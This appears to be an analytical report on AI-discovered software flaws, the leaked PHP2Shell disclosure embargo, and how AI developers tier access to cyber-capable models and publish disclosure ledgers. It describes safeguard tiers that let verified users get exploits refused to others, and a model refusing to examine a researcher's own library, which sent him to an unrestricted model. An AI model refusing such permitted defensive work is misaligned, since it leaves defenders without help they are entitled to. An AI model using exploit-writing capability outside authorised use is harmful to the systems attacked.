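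Other organisations prepared to deliver the fix. Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat each had to build their own packages, and so did the people who maintain PHP's official images on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team didn't know how to reach. Cloudflare and other companies prepared firewall rules to block attacks on sites that hadn't yet installed the patch. The PHP team also helped coordinate backports of the fix to versions it no longer supports.

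The process took 71 days from the first report to the release of the patch. A 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September and a 60-day deadline on 10 October, so under either one the flaws would have become public before the patch unless the finders had granted an exception.

The same case shows why a long embargo was dangerous. Three organisations reported the memory flaw within 13 days, after years in which apparently nobody had found a practical attack. Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, so their reports aren't good evidence of how often unconnected teams would find the same flaw. Wiz's report is better evidence, but one famous case isn't enough to estimate a general rate.

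### How the secret came out

The group planned to publish on Thursday 22 October at 15:00 UTC. The times below combine several accounts.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | A researcher tells the software distributor Chainguard that something is coming in PHP |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details; Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to spread online |
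| 20 October, about 19:30 | PHP announces that the release will come a day early |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software with the fix |
| 21 October, about six hours later | PHP releases the patches |

The leak began with a post on the forum Hacker News, according to Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026). A user cited a "reliable source" and claimed that two PHP flaws had the maximum severity score of 10.0. The real score was 9.2, and the release time in the post was an hour too late. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws existed.

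The user later said they hadn't known of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. So someone who knew about the embargo probably passed on the news without saying it was secret, or told a go-between who left that out.

The post had no technical details. PHP could have released the patches at once, but distributors were still packaging them, and many users would have had no easy way to update while attackers studied the change. As a compromise, the team made the release about a day earlier.

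Half an hour after PHP's announcement, Calif published a video of the exploit working against real targets. Calif deleted it, but copies spread. Greig reports that the PHP Foundation believes the video sped up other people's work on exploits. The Foundation's team checked several supposed exploits that circulated that evening and found that none worked.

### The dispute over Chainguard's images

Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the patch early so that its users could update when the flaws became public. On the morning of 21 October, it published container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) containing the fix. Greig quotes the Foundation's complaint that any attacker could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

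Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, decided to release the images early after a video call with several other researchers. They were open to everyone, not just Chainguard's customers. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports his three reasons: Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, a lot about the coming fixes was already public, and several security vendors in the group had confirmed exploits in the wild. Lorenc said the usual guidelines for coordinated disclosure allow an early release when there is evidence of such attacks. He apologised for the extra stress on PHP's maintainers but stood by the decision.

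Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation who wrote its statement, said the claim about exploits was false. He said the vendors had reported only people probing servers and trying to attack them. The Foundation's team had found no working exploit by the time of the release.

Other companies' observations fit Adermann's description better, though they also show that the attempts were real. Cloudflare reported attempted attacks. Amazon recorded one four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That was three days before the leak, so someone outside the group may already have known about the flaw, although a single attempt could also have been a researcher's test. Amazon may also have recognised the attempt only later, when it knew what to look for in its logs.

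Lorenc and Adermann also disagree about whether Chainguard warned anyone. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately, but Adermann says the PHP team heard nothing. Both could be right if Lorenc told other vendors but not the maintainers. Barnes points out that neither man says exactly who was told, or when.

Chainguard's position was unusual because it had independently found the flaw on 16 October, a day before it received the details. It could then have published its own discovery without breaking a promise. But as Moussouris notes, the images contained the patch it had received under the embargo.

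The decision is hard to justify on the evidence either side has given. It protected users of Chainguard's images about six hours earlier, but it also gave attackers those six hours to work out the flaw while most servers had no patch. Barnes argues that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing. Adermann says, however, that nobody had reported a successful attack by the time of the release.

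### Found again in one night

Lorenc's first reason deserves more weight than his claim about attacks. He says that on 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP. That night his team found the same issue using Chainguard's own tools and a frontier model given a basic prompt to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP. When the details arrived the next day, some of Chainguard's findings matched the original report.

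This hint was much vaguer than the one in Madhavapeddy's test on the OCaml library. If Lorenc's account is complete, it gave his team a reason to examine PHP but almost no help finding the flaw. Anyone who pointed a similar model at PHP with the same prompt might have found it too. PHP is one of the most obvious targets on the internet, so its safety would have depended largely on luck.

Lorenc's story may make the flaw seem easier to find than it was. He told it while defending his decision, which looks better the easier the flaw was to find. Chainguard's engineers are skilled, and only some of their findings matched, so someone had to pick out the ones that mattered. A scan of PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year had not made the full danger clear to the PHP team, which learned of it only from the reports in August and September.

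The forum post on 20 October revealed that there were two flaws and that they let an attacker run commands on a server. This gave the public a better hint than Chainguard had received. Chainguard had found the flaw overnight with less information, so other groups could have found it by the following morning. Waiting until 22 October as planned would have been reckless, and even the delay of about 23 hours that PHP chose was a gamble. PHP had to weigh the risk of waiting against leaving most users without packages they could install.

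### Why secrets get harder to keep as parties join

Moussouris argues that every finder becomes another party to the embargo and raises the odds of a leak. A simple model shows how quickly the odds can rise. Suppose each party has the same chance q of letting the secret out before the release, and that the parties act independently. With n parties, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^n

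The values of q in the table are illustrative.

| Risk per party | 3 parties | 10 parties | 30 parties | 100 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Under 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

If 100 parties share a secret, each has to be about 99.9% reliable to keep the total risk of a leak near 10%. Each party is an organisation in which several people may need to know, so many more than 100 people could make a mistake.

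The chance of a leak also depends on how long each party must keep the secret. Suppose each party has a 0.01% chance of leaking it on any one day. If 100 parties all know for 60 days, the chance of a leak is 45%. If ten know for 60 days and the other 90 only for the last five, it is 10%. This is a good reason to tell most vendors late. But PHP's distributors were still packaging the fix the day before the release, so later notice would have left more users without an update.

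Outsiders can also find the flaw while everyone who knows about it stays silent. If they find it at an average rate of λ per day, the chance that the secret survives for T days is

(1 − q)^n × e^(−λT)

If 100 very reliable parties each have a 0.1% risk of leaking the secret, and outsiders rediscover the flaws once every 60 days on average, the chance of keeping the secret for PHP's 71 days is only about 28%. Without any leaks it would be 31%, so nearly all the danger in this example comes from rediscovery. Faster repair would therefore help much more than stricter promises of silence.

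The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that leaks are independent. The forum post, Calif's video and Chainguard's images all came within 17 hours. Once the secret seems likely to get out, a company with a finished fix can protect its own users by publishing it, while most of the added danger falls on other companies' users. Each company then has more reason to publish first and more reason to fear that another will.

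An embargo has to include enough parties to protect users when the fix is released. If only the finders and the PHP team had known about the flaws, a leak would have been less likely, but on release day operators would have had source code and few packages. The decision to include another party should depend on how many users it can protect by knowing early, compared with the risk it adds. Including a distributor that serves millions of servers is easier to justify than including a small vendor whose customers could wait a few hours.

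### Shutdowns and attacks

Many operators didn't wait for the patches. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, Greig reports, and many sites had already gone offline in anticipation of the release, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). Other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to check that it had installed, InfoQ reports.

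The malware-scanning service VirusTotal found PHP on 5.1 million internet addresses. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, ran unsupported versions. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Both figures may include servers that an attacker couldn't break into, because the risk also depends on each server's set-up and other protections.

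Many of the exploits shown on social media were fake or misleading. Dusch said that several of those he checked worked only on a modified copy of PHP. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. There were no reports of mass exploitation by then.

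On 23 October, after the release, PHP published another advisory about a related problem, which Dusch called minor in comparison. PHP advised operators to keep one feature switched off until the next regular release. The November patches also repaired an incomplete fix.

### Was the alarm proportionate?

According to Slashdot's *Zoe Kleinman* (2026), Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, compared the flaws to an unexploded bomb and had never seen such a dramatic response to an attack that hadn't happened. Six weeks later, Irei asked whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

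The small number of known attacks doesn't show whether the shutdowns were necessary. Attackers may have failed because operators patched quickly, firewalls blocked the attempts and the most worried sites were offline. They may also have failed because a reliable exploit was hard to write, in which case some of the shutdowns were unnecessary. Nobody can separate these explanations without knowing what would have happened to similar sites that did nothing.

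Judging the decisions by what operators could know on the day is more useful. If a break-in would harm a site as much as 30 days offline, closing the site for 12 hours makes sense only when it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 1 in 60. For a site where a break-in would do as much harm as a year offline, such as one with sensitive government records, the threshold is 1 in 730.

Emergency patching was clearly proportionate by this test. It took most operators a few hours, and the flaws let a stranger take over some servers without a password. Shutdowns made sense for sites with sensitive data that had no patch or firewall rule ready. They were harder to justify for ordinary sites, since the Foundation had found no working public exploit. But operators had seen a real exploit in Calif's video, a false severity score of 10.0 and many fake demonstrations, and few of them could tell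 which to believe. The broken embargo probably made the response more drastic than an orderly release would have.

### Old problems, more often

Moussouris sees nothing fundamentally new in the failure. Accidental publication, speculation by other researchers and disputes over timing have troubled large disclosures since Kaminsky's in 2008. In her view, each added party makes a disclosure orders of magnitude more complex, and people using AI to look for flaws in the same basic software will make such cases much more common. She also thinks the research community is now too large for anyone to keep a secret by asking politely.

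The record mostly supports her. Pieter de Boer's rediscovery of the DNS flaw showed that, long before AI could help, a skilled person could find a flaw from a hint. AI has made this faster and greatly increased the number of people who can do it.

In 2008, the DNS flaw stayed secret until the patches were out. With PHP, a second company found the flaw on the same day as the first, a third found it within two weeks, and the news leaked before the release. If this is typical, AI seems likely to make each embargo harder to keep than it was in 2008, as well as changing the number of cases.

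### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI drew up a general plan from its two months of work on PHP and published it on the day of the release. The plan covers critical flaws that affect many products at once, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. OpenAI expects to find many more flaws of this kind and says it is already working on several.

| Stage | What happens | In the PHP case |
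|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm and fix | Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a patch; AI models look for ways around it and for related flaws | Calif's exploit convinced the team, and several developers worked on the repair full time |
| 2. Head start | Key organisations adapt the fix or prepare other protections | Distributors built packages, and Cloudflare prepared firewall rules |
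| 3. Government | Responders bring in public authorities | OpenAI and its partners contacted the White House, the US cyber agency CISA and international partners |
| 4. Wider circle | Maintainers tell more distributors, hosts and operators once the plans are firm | Close to 100 vendors were preparing for the release |
| 5. Support | Responders publish guidance and help operators install the patch | PHP published instructions and a follow-up advisory |

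The stages are ordered so that few parties have to keep the secret for long, since most are told only after the fix and the date are firm. Testing the patch with models in the first stage also reduces the risk of an incomplete fix, but can't eliminate it.

OpenAI uses three criteria to decide who should be told about flaws early: whether an organisation can protect others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision. Each participant gets only what its work requires, which can be anything from a list of warning signs to look for in network logs to a working exploit.

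Chainguard clearly met the first criterion, since it distributes software to others. The third is much harder to judge in advance. Lorenc says his company handles hundreds of disclosures a day, so it had plenty of experience with sensitive information, but it still decided to publish early.

The group would reconsider the release date if attackers exploited the flaw, news of it leaked, a public patch revealed it, or a stalled repair put users in greater danger. In the PHP case, the leak did bring the date forward, and the repair had been stalled since 2024, although nobody knew then how serious the flaw was.

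Zorz's list of triggers omits independent rediscovery, which should probably be on it. Chainguard's discovery on 16 October, four days before the leak, was a strong sign that others could find the flaw. The trigger for attacks also needs a clearer definition. Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about whether attempts counted as exploitation, and a group of 100 vendors can't settle that in the middle of the night. It would help to agree in advance on what evidence counts, who checks it and who may then change the date.

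The plan leaves open how long disclosure windows should be, how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak, and how to repair old versions that no longer get updates. OpenAI has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for advice on these questions. The PHP work only partly resolved the last one, because the team helped with backports but many old servers may never receive them.

Another question is whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to break into systems they own or have permission to manage, but can no longer log in to, and patch them from inside. OpenAI also imagines a system that would continuously scan the whole internet and either warn the owners of vulnerable sites or repair the sites itself. This could reach forgotten servers that nobody updates, but a faulty automatic repair could break thousands of them at once without anyone noticing.

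## Who gets the strongest models and the findings first?

The vendors that prepared for PHP's October release learned of two flaws before the public did. AI developers also give selected organisations early access to the models that find such flaws. Advance notice lets an organisation fix or block one flaw, but with a model it can search all its own code, including private code that outside researchers will never see.

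### How Anthropic chose Glasswing's members

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it named 11 partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

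Most of the named partners make products that other people depend on. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital outside Glasswing gets the patch too. This is a good reason to start with large software companies, but it applies less to banks, whose own code mostly serves their own customers. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but this did not benefit other banks' customers.

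Anthropic gave a clearer test when it added about 150 organisations in June. To qualify, an organisation had to have code that could lead to catastrophe if attacked successfully. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most members could affect more than 100 million people. New members, which Anthropic did not name, included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and they had to meet security requirements before using the model. An attack on a small town's water company would not affect that many people, but the company might benefit if the maker of its control software qualified.

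Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, Glasswing's 200 or so members made up about 0.1% of that group.

### Verified access

OpenAI relied more on people applying for access. In May, its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards. People whose identity and purpose OpenAI had verified got fewer refusals. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses the fewest requests.

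OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in the web framework React. The ordinary model refused to write an exploit and offered a tool to check for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on. It refused to attack a live website even for the verified user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for such an attack.

In August OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. Blue therefore makes almost no difference to work that resembles an attack, though it helps with everyday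 defence.

Anthropic opened its Mythos models to applicants on 6 October through its enlarged *Cyber Verification Program*. The table shows both companies' tiers in early December, using OpenAI's current rules for Daybreak.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Newest models with relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Organisations and individuals | Confirming flaws, studying malware, responding to attacks | Mythos 5.2 |
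| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Confirming flaws, studying malware, checking patches | GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and flaw research | GPT-6.2 Astra, or GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

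Volunteer maintainers can now apply to use Anthropic's strongest security model, which only about 50 organisations could use in April. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days. OpenAI offers individuals less, because its newest general models keep their normal safeguards under Blue.

Applicants for the higher tiers must provide more paperwork. For Red Team access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, proof of recent work and a business registration at least a year old. The registration rule could exclude a new firm even if its staff are skilled. Anthropic also requires controls such as background checks and company-managed devices.

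### What general release changed

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing's members. Both use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems detect requests about hacking and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the public got the new model's general abilities but not its ability to attack software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no clear timeline for giving more defenders access to Mythos 5.

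Since then, safeguards have come to matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a test of how well models rediscover known flaws. Opus 5.5, which the public can use with safeguards on, scored 81.3% with them off, while Mythos 5.1, a restricted model, scored 78.3%.

Safeguards also hinder defenders. When Fable refused to examine Madhavapeddy's own web library, he turned to DeepSeek. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can run the models on their own machines. No company can then verify the users or cut them off. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported in September that rapid progress in these models was raising fears that AI-enabled attacks would come sooner than expected.

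In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Once attackers can run an equally capable model without checks, denying defenders access to the restricted model no longer protects anyone.

### The confidentiality terms

Glasswing's first terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Taken literally, they barred a bank from warning banks outside Glasswing about a flaw it had found in a common payment program. Quartz reports that in May 2026 Anthropic began telling partners they could reveal their membership and share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public. Partners still have to allow time for patches and leave out details that would help attackers.

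Anthropic says the partners themselves had asked for secrecy because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their membership became known. The second fear was reasonable, since most partners had found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month, and attackers could have used a membership list to find software with many unpatched flaws.

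Anthropic said it made the change because the programme had matured and wider sharing would help defenders most. It was also under pressure. According to Tech Brew, the change came in the week before Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. On that timeline, the letter can't have caused the change, though earlier criticism may have.

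The new terms allow partners to share findings but don't require it, so a partner can still warn its business allies before its competitors find out. According to Quartz, US banks with access to Mythos have passed findings to community and regional banks that don't have it. There are no public figures on how many flaws they shared or how quickly.

### Was the head start worth it?

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because other developers would soon have similar models and no company could yet reliably prevent their misuse. It argued that early access would give the maintainers of the most widely used software time to find and fix flaws before attackers could find them.

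Members had six months before Anthropic opened the Mythos models to applications, and some used the time well. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. But a head start protects users only if somebody can write and install the fixes before it ends. Open-source projects gained much less, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them still had no known patch in November.

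OpenAI argues for verifying many defenders instead of choosing a few. By early September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), though it did not say how many had Red access. An attacker could steal an account or pass as a defender. If, for illustration, each organisation had a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of its access, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000.

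A stolen account does less lasting harm than a leaked secret because the company can shut the account down, though it would have to act fast. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known Windows flaw. Both companies monitor how approved users work with their models, and OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

A short head start for the makers of widely used software was easy to justify in April, when there were few safeguards and few comparable models. Making everyone else wait until October was harder to justify, because OpenAI was already giving verified applicants access to capable models in May.

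### Small utilities, hospitals and local banks

Glasswing gave large companies early warning, and it also let them learn how to run the models and sort the results while smaller competitors waited. Anthropic replies that ordinary models can already find many flaws. In May it began offering other qualifying customers the tools that partners had developed.

In August Anthropic also announced that security companies would build Mythos 5 into tools that hospitals and utilities already use. As with Claude Security, users receive only a defined result and can't prompt the model directly. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic argues this removes much of the risk, because attackers would most want unrestricted use of the model. A hospital with no security researchers probably loses little, since it needs the patches more than it needs the model.

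OpenAI has offered small operators the most. In September it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it aims to use up within six months. It gives priority to US water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, and community banks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the $1 billion is not cash. Credits can pay for scans, but not for a technician to install the patches. After the six months, a utility that relies on the tools may have to start paying for them.

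There is little evidence yet of what these operators have gained. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. It says teams used this support to find and fix flaws while the water kept running, but it doesn't say how many flaws or how many utilities. It also says that utilities that together serve more than half of the US population attended a meeting in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that this figure measures attendance.

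OpenAI is also training state and local defenders through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of US public bodies. But Axios reports that many operators also lack workers who understand how to protect physical systems such as pumps and power lines. Even if a model correctly identifies a flaw in a pump's controller, someone has to know whether the pump can safely stop for an update.

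### Organisations outside the United States

All 11 of Glasswing's named launch partners are based in the United States. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of them, citing the Financial Times, all friendly to the United States, including France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America. In India, a small number of undisclosed organisations got access, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. The telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join publicly, Hale (2026) reported on 10 June in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*.

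Two days later, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer because the US government had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. When the government lifted the controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that it had restored access for "a set of US organizations". Foreign members learned that they could lose the model overnight through no fault of their own. A bank or power company that relies on one restricted American model for its defences has good reason to keep an alternative ready.

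Tech Brew reported in May that OpenAI and the French company Mistral were offering their own models to European banks that wanted something like Mythos. Anthropic was due to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, on the weaknesses Mythos had found. A briefing can warn regulators in countries without access to Mythos, but it doesn't let banks there use the model to search their own code.

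OpenAI's $1 billion programme also starts in the United States. In September the company said it intended to extend the programme to partner countries within weeks.

### When subscribers get fixes first

Organizations can also get early protection without joining Glasswing. In June, Chainguard, the distributor that published PHP's fix early, launched a coalition called Athena. Its members submit secret findings, many of them from Glasswing and Daybreak, and choose who may see them and for how long. Chainguard checks for duplicates and gives members repaired software before the flaws become public. By July, it said it had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities.

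Writing for OpenUK, Saini criticises both this model and IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell. Volunteers wrote much of the software and everyone uses it, but paying members get the repairs first. Others who run the same code, such as charities, have to wait for the public fix. One part of Lightwell served only financial companies at launch, and its partners include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Visa.

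The companies reply that attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit within hours, so early publication would hurt people who can't update quickly. Saini calls this reasoning "not obviously wrong" but thinks it is too early to tell whether promises like Red Hat's to pass its fixes on to the original projects will be enough.

How long non-members wait for a fix matters most. If members get it one day early, this works much like an ordinary embargo, but a two-month lead gives attackers two months to obtain the repaired version and compare it with the public one while non-members have no patch. Saini therefore wants vendors to publish the time between a member's fix and the public fix, which no vendor does.

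### Who chooses the beneficiaries

Any fair selection would probably have included Microsoft, Google and Amazon, because so many people depend on their software. But all three sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so Anthropic was choosing among its business partners. Published criteria and open applications have since reduced this problem.

The companies still make the decisions, and they don't always agree. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because these organisations might pass on the model's abilities or use them for other purposes. OpenAI lists defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's existing users. A contractor could therefore meet more caution from Anthropic than from OpenAI. OpenAI's criteria for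 early notice of critical flaws also depend on its own view of who can protect others, although maintainers make the final decision about early notice.

Early members keep an advantage too. Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members into its highest tier without a new review for current models. A newcomer has to show that it is allowed to test critical systems and that the tier below isn't enough. Anthropic then reviews the application with the US government, with no target date for a decision. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides on the new application.

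In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing's. Such a body could choose members by how many people they protect rather than by what they buy. It could also reserve places for small utilities and for countries that AI developers have little commercial reason to serve.

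## What can outsiders check about these programmes?

Without an independent body of that kind, outsiders depend largely on what the developers choose to publish. At first the developers published very little. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found more than 500 flaws, but listed only three. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, noted that none of the three seemed to have a CVE record, and wondered about the rest.

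To judge such a programme, an observer would need to know how many unfixed flaws the developer holds, how long it has held them, how serious they are and who knows about them. The observer would also need to know whether the developer met its deadlines and who profits from the findings.

### What each developer publishes

Anthropic publishes totals for each stage of its open-source scans, from first suspicion to patch.

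OpenAI keeps its reports private by default and does not promise a public count in its policy. For Patch the Planet, though, Trail of Bits runs a public tally, *Issues found*, which lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, and 213 more had an open proposed fix. The other 1,357 are listed only as reported or confirmed. Many entries link to the proposed fix, so anyone can read the code and see whether the project accepted it. In June, Trail of Bits warned in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that its count of public reports and fixes was too low, because several projects take reports through private channels.

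Google's Big Sleep team published a list of flaws that named the affected software and rated each flaw's impact, but withheld the details of each flaw until maintainers had fixed it, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. For every open report, Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product and the date.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
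| How many flaws | Totals for its open-source scans | Tally for Patch the Planet | Every open report |
| How long held | Discovery dates of reported flaws | No | Date of each report |
| How serious | Ratings of reported flaws | Ratings of listed bugs | No |
| Who knows | Project named after the window closes | Project named for listed bugs | Vendor named at once |
| Deadlines met | Only for published flaws | It sets no deadlines | Yes, with a list of overdue flaws |
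| Who profits | No | No | No |

### Anthropic's dashboard and ledger

Anthropic opened its dashboard on 22 May 2026. It shows totals, followed by lists of the CVE records and GitHub advisories that came out of the scans, and a disclosure ledger with one entry for each finding. The ledger's counter stood at 7,349 on 2 November.

An entry shows more as the finding moves towards full disclosure. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer about the flaw, the public sees only a date and a long code called a hash. Once Anthropic has reported it, the entry also shows its status, severity ratings and date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic adds the project's name, the type of flaw and a link to a page about it. On 2 November the dashboard listed 95 of the 230 CVE records that numbering authorities had issued for Anthropic's findings.

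Anthropic's use of the word "disclosed" can mislead a casual reader. On its dashboard, a flaw counts as disclosed once Anthropic has told the maintainer, even if the public still knows nothing about it.

### How a hash can prove that a finding existed

A hash is a code that a fixed calculation produces from a text. Suppose a finder discovers a flaw in a login page on 1 March and wants to be able to prove this later without helping attackers now. The finder reduces the discovery to the word LOGIN and gives each letter its place in the alphabet. Starting with the first letter's number, the finder multiplies the total by 31, adds the number of the next letter, keeps the last three digits, and repeats this to the end of the word:

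L = 12

12 × 31 + 15 = 387

387 × 31 + 7 = 12,004, which leaves 4

4 × 31 + 9 = 133

133 × 31 + 14 = 4,137, which leaves 137

The finder publishes 137 on 1 March. Nobody can tell which word it stands for, because many words give the same result. On 1 May, after the patch, the finder publishes the word LOGIN, and anyone can repeat the sum and get 137. If the finder had changed the word to LOGIC, the sum would give 126, and anyone checking would see that the word had been changed.

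This toy version is too weak for real use. It has only 1,000 possible results, so a dishonest finder could easily come up with a second word that also gives 137. Anthropic uses a standard calculation called SHA-3-512, which has about 10^154 possible results. No known method can find two documents with the same result.

A hash also hides a text only if the text is hard to guess. An attacker could run every word in the dictionary through the toy calculation and see which ones match. Anthropic hashes a long document that contains the project's name, the flaw's location in the code, the severity ratings, a full description and the steps that trigger the flaw. An attacker would have to guess the whole document, character for character, to find a match.

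### What the hashes can't prove

A hash proves that a document existed by the time somebody else saw the hash, but it doesn't prove the date that Anthropic prints beside it. In May, Anthropic described the ledger as a way to prove the commitment date. It now warns that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. To be sure of a date, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger saved that day.

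The hashes also can't show that the ledger is complete, because outsiders would have nothing to check if Anthropic found a flaw and never listed it. Anthropic's description of the ledger has also become weaker on this point. In the May version, Anthropic promised a hash for every finding that maintainers had received and whose window was still open. In the November version, it refers only to "findings we have reported or plan to report", without the word "every".

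A matching hash also does not mean that the flaw is real or that the severity rating is right. If Claude rated a harmless bug as critical in March, the hash proves only that Claude gave it that rating.

A developer could also cheat by listing thousands of vague guesses and revealing only those that turned out to be correct. Anthropic's rule is never to remove a hash, even after it withdraws a finding or marks it as a duplicate. This makes such cheating easier to spot, because outsiders can count how many entries came to nothing.

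### VulnCheck's audits

The most persistent outside checks come from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities.

| Date in 2026 | What Garrity examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | All CVE records that mention Anthropic | One tied directly to Glasswing |
| 9 June | The ledger and the dashboard's totals | 27 fixed entries, 88 advisories claimed |
| 28 July | The ledger and Anthropic's deadlines | No new entries since May, more than 150 findings overdue |
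| September | The ledger, the advisory lists and the totals | 202 fixed entries, 421 patches claimed |

For the April audit, VulnCheck found no complete list of Anthropic's discoveries, so Garrity searched the CVE database for the word "anthropic". The search returned 75 records, of which 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products that connect to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, and 28 of those described flaws in Firefox. Only one, a flaw in FreeBSD, was explicitly linked to Glasswing.

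The count came eight days after Glasswing's launch, when most of its findings were still secret, so it is weak evidence of how much the programme would eventually find. The method also depends on a credits field that each numbering authority fills in differently. Garrity attributed all nine wolfSSL records to the security firm Calif, although his own table shows one credited to an Anthropic researcher.

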